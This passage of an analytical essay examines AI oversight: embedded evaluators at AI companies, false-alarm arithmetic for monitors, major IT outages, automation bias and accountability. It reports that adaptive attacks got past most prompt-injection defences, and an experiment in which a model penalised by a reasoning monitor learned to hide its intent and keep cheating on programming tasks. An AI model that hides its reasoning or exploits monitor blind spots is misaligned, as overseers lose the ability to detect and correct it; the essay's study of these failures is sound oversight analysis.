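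OpenAI's other three arrangements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the fourth assessor, Goodfire, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training, and that its work is mainly for those researchers. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing, though it may make the models safer.

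Several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after he served as its contact for the July investigators, calls "employee-like access" an overpromise that the company wants to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Both critics are right that the access is not employee-like, but four outside teams will examine things that outsiders could not previously see.

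Anthropic's terms for METR are stronger, but they do not apply to its other evaluators. Those at the lowest of its three access levels, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Even the highest level allows important redactions, as in METR's review of Anthropic's research that autumn.

Six people are also very few for a company of this size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He recommends treating their work as a pilot and adding people as the models become more capable. The team can partly avoid this problem by testing a few important claims, but then it should say which claims it left out.

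### Keeping a permanent auditor independent

An auditor who is always present may gradually become part of management. If an embedded evaluator advises a company on how to monitor its agents and the monitoring later fails, the evaluator has to judge their own advice. Managers may also stop checking for mistakes themselves because they expect the auditor to find them. And an auditor who shares an office with the staff every day may find it harder to criticise them.

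Evaluators can prevent the first two problems by reporting faults without designing the repairs or approving releases. They still need a way to raise urgent dangers. For example, an evaluator who had seen the 27 June alert might have questioned the decision to let OpenAI's test continue, and could have taken the matter to the board. The company would still have been responsible for stopping the test.

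Rotation reduces personal attachment. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over after five years at most. But new evaluators need time to understand a company's systems. If that takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year term but 5% of a five-year term. A company can replace one or two members of a team at a time, so that those who stay can train the newcomers.

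Rotating evaluators between companies is harder because the companies fear leaks. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators discussed barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once and having company employees watch them work. The first measure would reduce the already small number of available experts, and the second could discourage employees from speaking openly. Anthropic's arrangement is better in this respect because it instead keeps the embedded METR team's information from METR's other staff.

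The evidence for separate funding is stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system at randomly chosen factories. The new system assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the funding.

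AI companies still choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, though Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. This conflicts with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026). That open letter, by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, rejects evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess.

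METR takes no payment for such assessments, although it accepts computing credit. It can afford to refuse payment because it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its August announcement. But donors can have interests too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many evaluators share funders and that people move between evaluators and the AI companies. In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he finds that the forum's detailed rules overlook recent employment and pending job offers. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after they evaluate it would close part of this gap.

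Bak-Coleman also points out that an evaluator may soften its findings to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, because they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions. The admission makes their report more credible, but it also shows that refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent.

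Protected logs let others check the auditor as well as the company. In a 2004 paper, Alles, Alexander Kogan and Vasarhelyi proposed recording a continuous auditor's own tests and decisions in a "black box" log, so that a third party could review them later. For an embedded evaluator, such a log could include every request for data and the company's answer. A reviewer could then see whether the evaluator ignored a warning or the company refused access.

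Auditors' right to publish matters most when their findings are unwelcome. They should be able to publish their conclusions, the limits on their access and whether anything was redacted, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the auditors found nothing or were not allowed to look. A company that dislikes a report can still decline to renew a voluntary arrangement. Only a law that guarantees access and lets someone other than the company choose the auditor would remove that threat.

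## How automated overseers fail

The three positions differ most on whether a fast program is reliable enough to act without a person. Its mistakes can each be minor but numerous enough to overwhelm a company, or it can make the same mistake everywhere at once. When the program usually works, the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes also tend to lose the habit of checking.

### Rare harm and false alarms

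A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. When harm is rare, even a low rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a company's systems record 10 million events a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 10,100 alarms a day, about 1% of them real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 105 people working eight hours a day to review them all.

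If h is the share of events that are harmful, s the share of these that the monitor catches, and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

h × s / (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

About half the alarms are real when f is roughly h × s, which here is one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
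|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% | 105 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% | 2 |

A monitor that catches less harm can therefore be more useful. Suppose the company has only 20 reviewers, who can handle 1,920 alarms a day. If they pick at random from the first monitor's 10,100 alarms, they reach about 19 of the 99 real ones. A stricter monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.001% might catch only 80% of the harm, but it would raise only about 180 alarms. The reviewers can check all of these and find the 80 real ones.

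Reviewers may also make more mistakes when real alarms are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Two years later, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of these misses disappeared if people could correct their previous answer. Some volunteers had evidently pressed "no" out of habit and noticed too late. A company should therefore at least let reviewers reopen an alarm they have just dismissed.

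A program that acts alone needs no reviewers, but all its mistakes take effect. If each of the 10,000 daily false alarms isolates a computer for an hour, about 420 healthy computers are offline at any moment. One wrong isolation does little harm, which is why isolation makes a good pre-authorised action, but few companies could work with hundreds of computers offline. A cap on isolations per hour would prevent this, although a real attack on many computers would also reach the cap. When the cap is reached, the program should call a person.

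### Measured errors of AI monitors

Few developers publish error rates for monitors in real use. Anthropic did so in March 2026 for a monitor that decides whether its programming agent, Claude Code, may take an action without asking the user. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check, which looks only at flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%.

But the second check also cleared some harmful actions, which raised the share of real oversteps that got through from 6% to 17% (9 of 52). With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

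Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a mistake. For the company with 10 million events a day, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would mean 40,000 false alarms a day. The same rate is tolerable in Claude Code because a blocked agent usually tries a safer method, and the user is notified only after several blocks.

Error rates also rise when someone tries to fool the monitor. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against malicious instructions to language models, including filters that screen a model's inputs. According to the papers that introduced them, most of the defences stopped nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. They had more time and expertise than a typical attacker, but a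 group of AI agents that can try thousands of variations may soon have similar advantages.

Ordinary security filters make mistakes on a large scale even when no one is attacking them. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* reports that in August 2026 a bug caused Google's automated systems to label hundreds of harmless sites on its blogging service as malicious. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that Microsoft's security software has also flagged links to Google Search as dangerous. These incidents show that a false alarm rate measured last month may not hold after the next update, though they are anecdotes and don't establish how often such filters are wrong.

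### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers. Computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, which is quick for people, but this only helped computers that had not yet received it. CrowdStrike's software starts early and runs in the core of the operating system so that attackers cannot get in first. As a result, many computers with the update crashed again before they could download a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. It took ten days for the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike to return to about 99% of its usual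 level.

The affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, calls the event potentially one of the largest IT outages in history. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that it cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* describes a study that found disruption at at least 759 US hospitals. The researchers checked remotely which hospital systems still responded, so their count doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

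CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small fault in a function introduced that February. The function's definition called for 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The first four updates to use the function accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never looked for it. An update on 19 July required a particular value, and the software crashed when it tried to read the missing 21st.

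Speed and uniformity turned this small fault into a global outage. If CrowdStrike had released the update gradually, it would have seen the first crashes and stopped the rollout. If the world's airlines had used many different security products, one bad update would have hit only a few of them.

Suppose the security software at each of 100 companies fails on one day in a thousand. If the companies use unrelated products, one of them has a failure about every ten days, and the others can take over some of its work. If they all use the same product, the average number of failures is the same, but all 100 companies fail together about once every thousand days, and none can help the others.

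### Releasing updates in stages

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent updates like the one on 19 July to everyone at once. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company designed these updates to respond to new threats "at operational speed".

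If CrowdStrike had started with one in a thousand of the 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, about 8,500 would have crashed.

Waiting leaves most customers without the new protection for a while. If an update has a chance q of being faulty, a faulty one would cause a loss L, and the new protection would prevent harm worth v per hour, then waiting w hours is worthwhile if

q × L > v × w

This assumes that the first group reveals the fault. If L is the $5.4 billion estimate and one update in 10,000 is faulty, the left side is $540,000. Waiting an hour is then worthwhile unless the update would prevent more than $540,000 of damage in that hour, as it might during a worldwide attack. But the update of 19 July collected data on possible attack techniques, so CrowdStrike had little reason to hurry. The company now sends such updates to progressively larger groups and lets customers decide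 when to install them.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, made the same kind of mistake twice in late 2025. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a database change on 18 November doubled the size of a file that helps it recognise automated visitors. The file spread throughout Cloudflare's network, and the software that read it failed, making websites unavailable for about two hours.

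The outage on 5 December began while Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a defence to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the defence, so they turned the tool off through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) explains that this used a kill switch for misbehaving rules, which nobody had ever applied to a rule of this type. The switch triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed for about 25 minutes. Kill switches are software too, and someone has to test them on everything they may have to stop.

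Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary". By May 2026 the company had introduced staged releases for most such changes, with automatic withdrawal if something goes wrong. It had also changed its programs so that one that receives a file it cannot read keeps using the last working version or, if there is none, may let traffic through unchecked. Oswal and Cadeddu's enforcement program for AI agents does the opposite and refuses everything when it breaks down. A website that briefly admits some unwanted visitors does less harm than one that shuts out everybody, but an unchecked agent with access to a bank account could do far more harm.

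Staged rollouts do not reveal dormant faults. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Waiting an hour, or even a month, would not have exposed the defect.

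It is unclear whether haste caused the other outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the NSA linked them to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found. But in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), the research chief of Downdetector, which collects outage reports, sees "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. The government found no sign of an attack or a common cause. If the banks are right, faster discovery of flaws has made repair less safe, because companies cut short the testing that catches faulty patches.

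### When overseer and overseen share a flaw

CrowdStrike had a program that checked every update before release. It approved the faulty one because the program and the update relied on the same wrong definition, which called for 21 pieces of information.

Correlated failure of this kind limits what extra monitors can achieve. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, two monitors together miss 1%. But if 8% of harmful actions fall into a blind spot that all the monitors share, then n monitors together miss

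0.08 + 0.92 × (0.02 / 0.92)ⁿ

| Number of monitors | Missed if errors are independent | Missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.00% |

No number of such monitors can get below 8%.

Language models share many errors. In a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Also in 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Both studies used test questions, so they don't show how often a monitor misses an agent's theft because it shares the agent's weaknesses. But they are a good reason to doubt that a monitor from another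 company is fully independent.

Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding another similar model. A spending cap does not depend on what an agent writes, so a clever explanation cannot bypass it. Claude Code's monitor and the agent it checks are both Anthropic models, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the monitor's input so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something.

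Training can also teach an agent to get around its monitor. In March 2025 OpenAI described an experiment in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. When OpenAI penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating. A developer that penalises agents for setting off a monitor may therefore see fewer alarms even if the agents behave no better.

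A harmful result can also arise when every monitor works correctly. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives the example of a bank loan system in which two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories. In both groups, true scores average 600 points with a standard deviation of 50. To be cautious, the bank's AI subtracts 10 points from applicants with long histories and 40 from those with short ones, then approves everyone who still has at least 600. It approves 42% of applicants with long histories and 21% of those with short ones.

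A monitor that checks whether applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision finds nothing wrong. If the bank's fraud checks and credit limits rely on the same data, they may disadvantage the same people again. Only someone who compares results between groups will notice. Researchers at Banco Santander's AI lab propose a system for doing so, but have tried it only in simulations.

### Automatic systems that provoke each other

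Two automatic systems can each follow a sensible rule and still drive one another to an absurd result. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook about flies on Amazon for $1.7 million. Two booksellers were using programs to set their prices. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, perhaps because that seller did not own the book and planned to buy a copy if someone ordered it. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

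0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The programs updated about once a day. Ten days later the higher price had reached $23.7 million, and then a person apparently noticed.

The same multiplication applies to any pair of systems that respond to each other. If each unit of A's activity causes g units of B's, and each unit of B's causes k units of A's, the exchange grows whenever g × k exceeds 1. Either owner can test their own system and find it harmless, because the growth depends on both systems. A price ceiling of $500 in either program would have ended the spiral.

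In October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, interfered with each other. The program maintained the list of addresses that customers' software uses to find an important database service, and AWS ran several copies so that the work would continue if one failed. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced the current list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses. The programs could not repair the damage, so AWS engineers restored the list by hand. The database was unavailable for almost three hours.

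Later the same day, an automatic health check kept taking working equipment out of service and putting it back, because new servers joined before their network connections were ready. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic removal.

An attacker can also trigger a defence on purpose. If a company's software locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone with a list of usernames can lock out the entire staff. If two banks both use AI defenders, an attacker might fake suspicious traffic between them so that each bank's program cuts off the other bank. No documented case of this is widely known, and simple limits would make it less likely. For example, a program could stop reacting and call a person after a set number of responses to the same partner. Automatic blocks could also expire unless someone renews them.

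### The people above the machines

In all these cases, a person eventually had to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are badly placed to do this. Engineers automate the work they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who must handle the hardest situations with little practice. The operator must also watch for rare faults, but research had shown that people cannot watch a display attentively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get little experience of taking over.

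She also anticipated the problem of machine speed. If a computer is given a decision because it is faster than a person and can consider more information, nobody can check in real time whether it follows its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed about 55% of the automated system's errors, even though the information they needed was in front of them.

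In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

More experienced doctors did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Real AI systems may be wrong less often than the one in this experiment, which would give doctors even more reason to trust them.

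Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Another Anthropic study that year suggests that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), which may be a better use of their attention if the agent's mistakes are reversible.

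A company can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding harmful test requests and counting how many they approve. Airport security services already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. The test requests also keep reviewers used to finding something, which should reduce the misses that Wolfe and colleagues observed. The company must make sure that an approved test request does nothing.

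Loss of skill is harder to notice. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital whose AI breaks down would be worse off than one that never had it.

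The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. This practice takes time, which reduces the savings that justified the automation, so companies will probably neglect it unless someone requires it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses some of these problems by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to show that reviewers catch errors, and being aware of automation bias doesn't remove it.

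The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, 4% get past both. But both reviewers see the same two faces and perhaps the same confidence score. If the same resemblances mislead them both, almost 20% could still get through.

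### Who answers for an automated decision

Critics argue that automated oversight protects companies more than the public. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, describes how this "liability laundering" works. Companies first deploy systems that people cannot keep up with. A radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift, for example, takes on the legal liability without doing the checking that the signature implies. The companies then buy monitoring software built on similar models and present its clean reports to regulators as proof of care. The post compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them.

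The post offers little evidence that this is common. Its main example is a law firm that filed documents citing court cases an AI had invented, and one failure doesn't prove that human review can never work. But the basic worry has older support. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

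For example, in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software did not recognise that she was crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. US accident investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's weak safety management. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, but she had not chosen the braking settings or the size of the crew.

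Defenders of automated oversight can reply that responsibility belongs with whoever sets the limits. The law firm Katten's *When AI Runs Itself* (2026) points to US brokers, which must name the people who supervise their automated systems and generally cannot escape liability by blaming the software. It suggests that a firm with a highly autonomous AI likewise appoint a senior person who answers for the AI's conduct, understands it well enough to know when to intervene, and has the authority to pause it.

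This reply is good but incomplete. A named person can't fairly answer for each of 10 million automatic decisions a day, but can answer for the threshold at which a program acts, the number of actions it may take in an hour, and whether anyone tested its kill switch. People make these decisions slowly and in advance. If the person has to record them, an investigator can later judge whether they were reasonable given what the company knew.

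Britain has applied this idea to banks since 2016. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customer records to a new computer system, and the failure that followed locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure a key supplier was ready. The regulator held him responsible for a decision made before the failure, not for reacting too slowly during it.

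The penalty came five years later and was tiny compared with the £48.65 million that TSB paid. A named person can also become another crumple zone if the company gives them the title without the budget or the power to say no. Knight Capital's chief executive had both and still signed a certificate for controls that did not work. The named person therefore needs test results from someone who does not report to them, and the right to delay a launch until those results are good enough.
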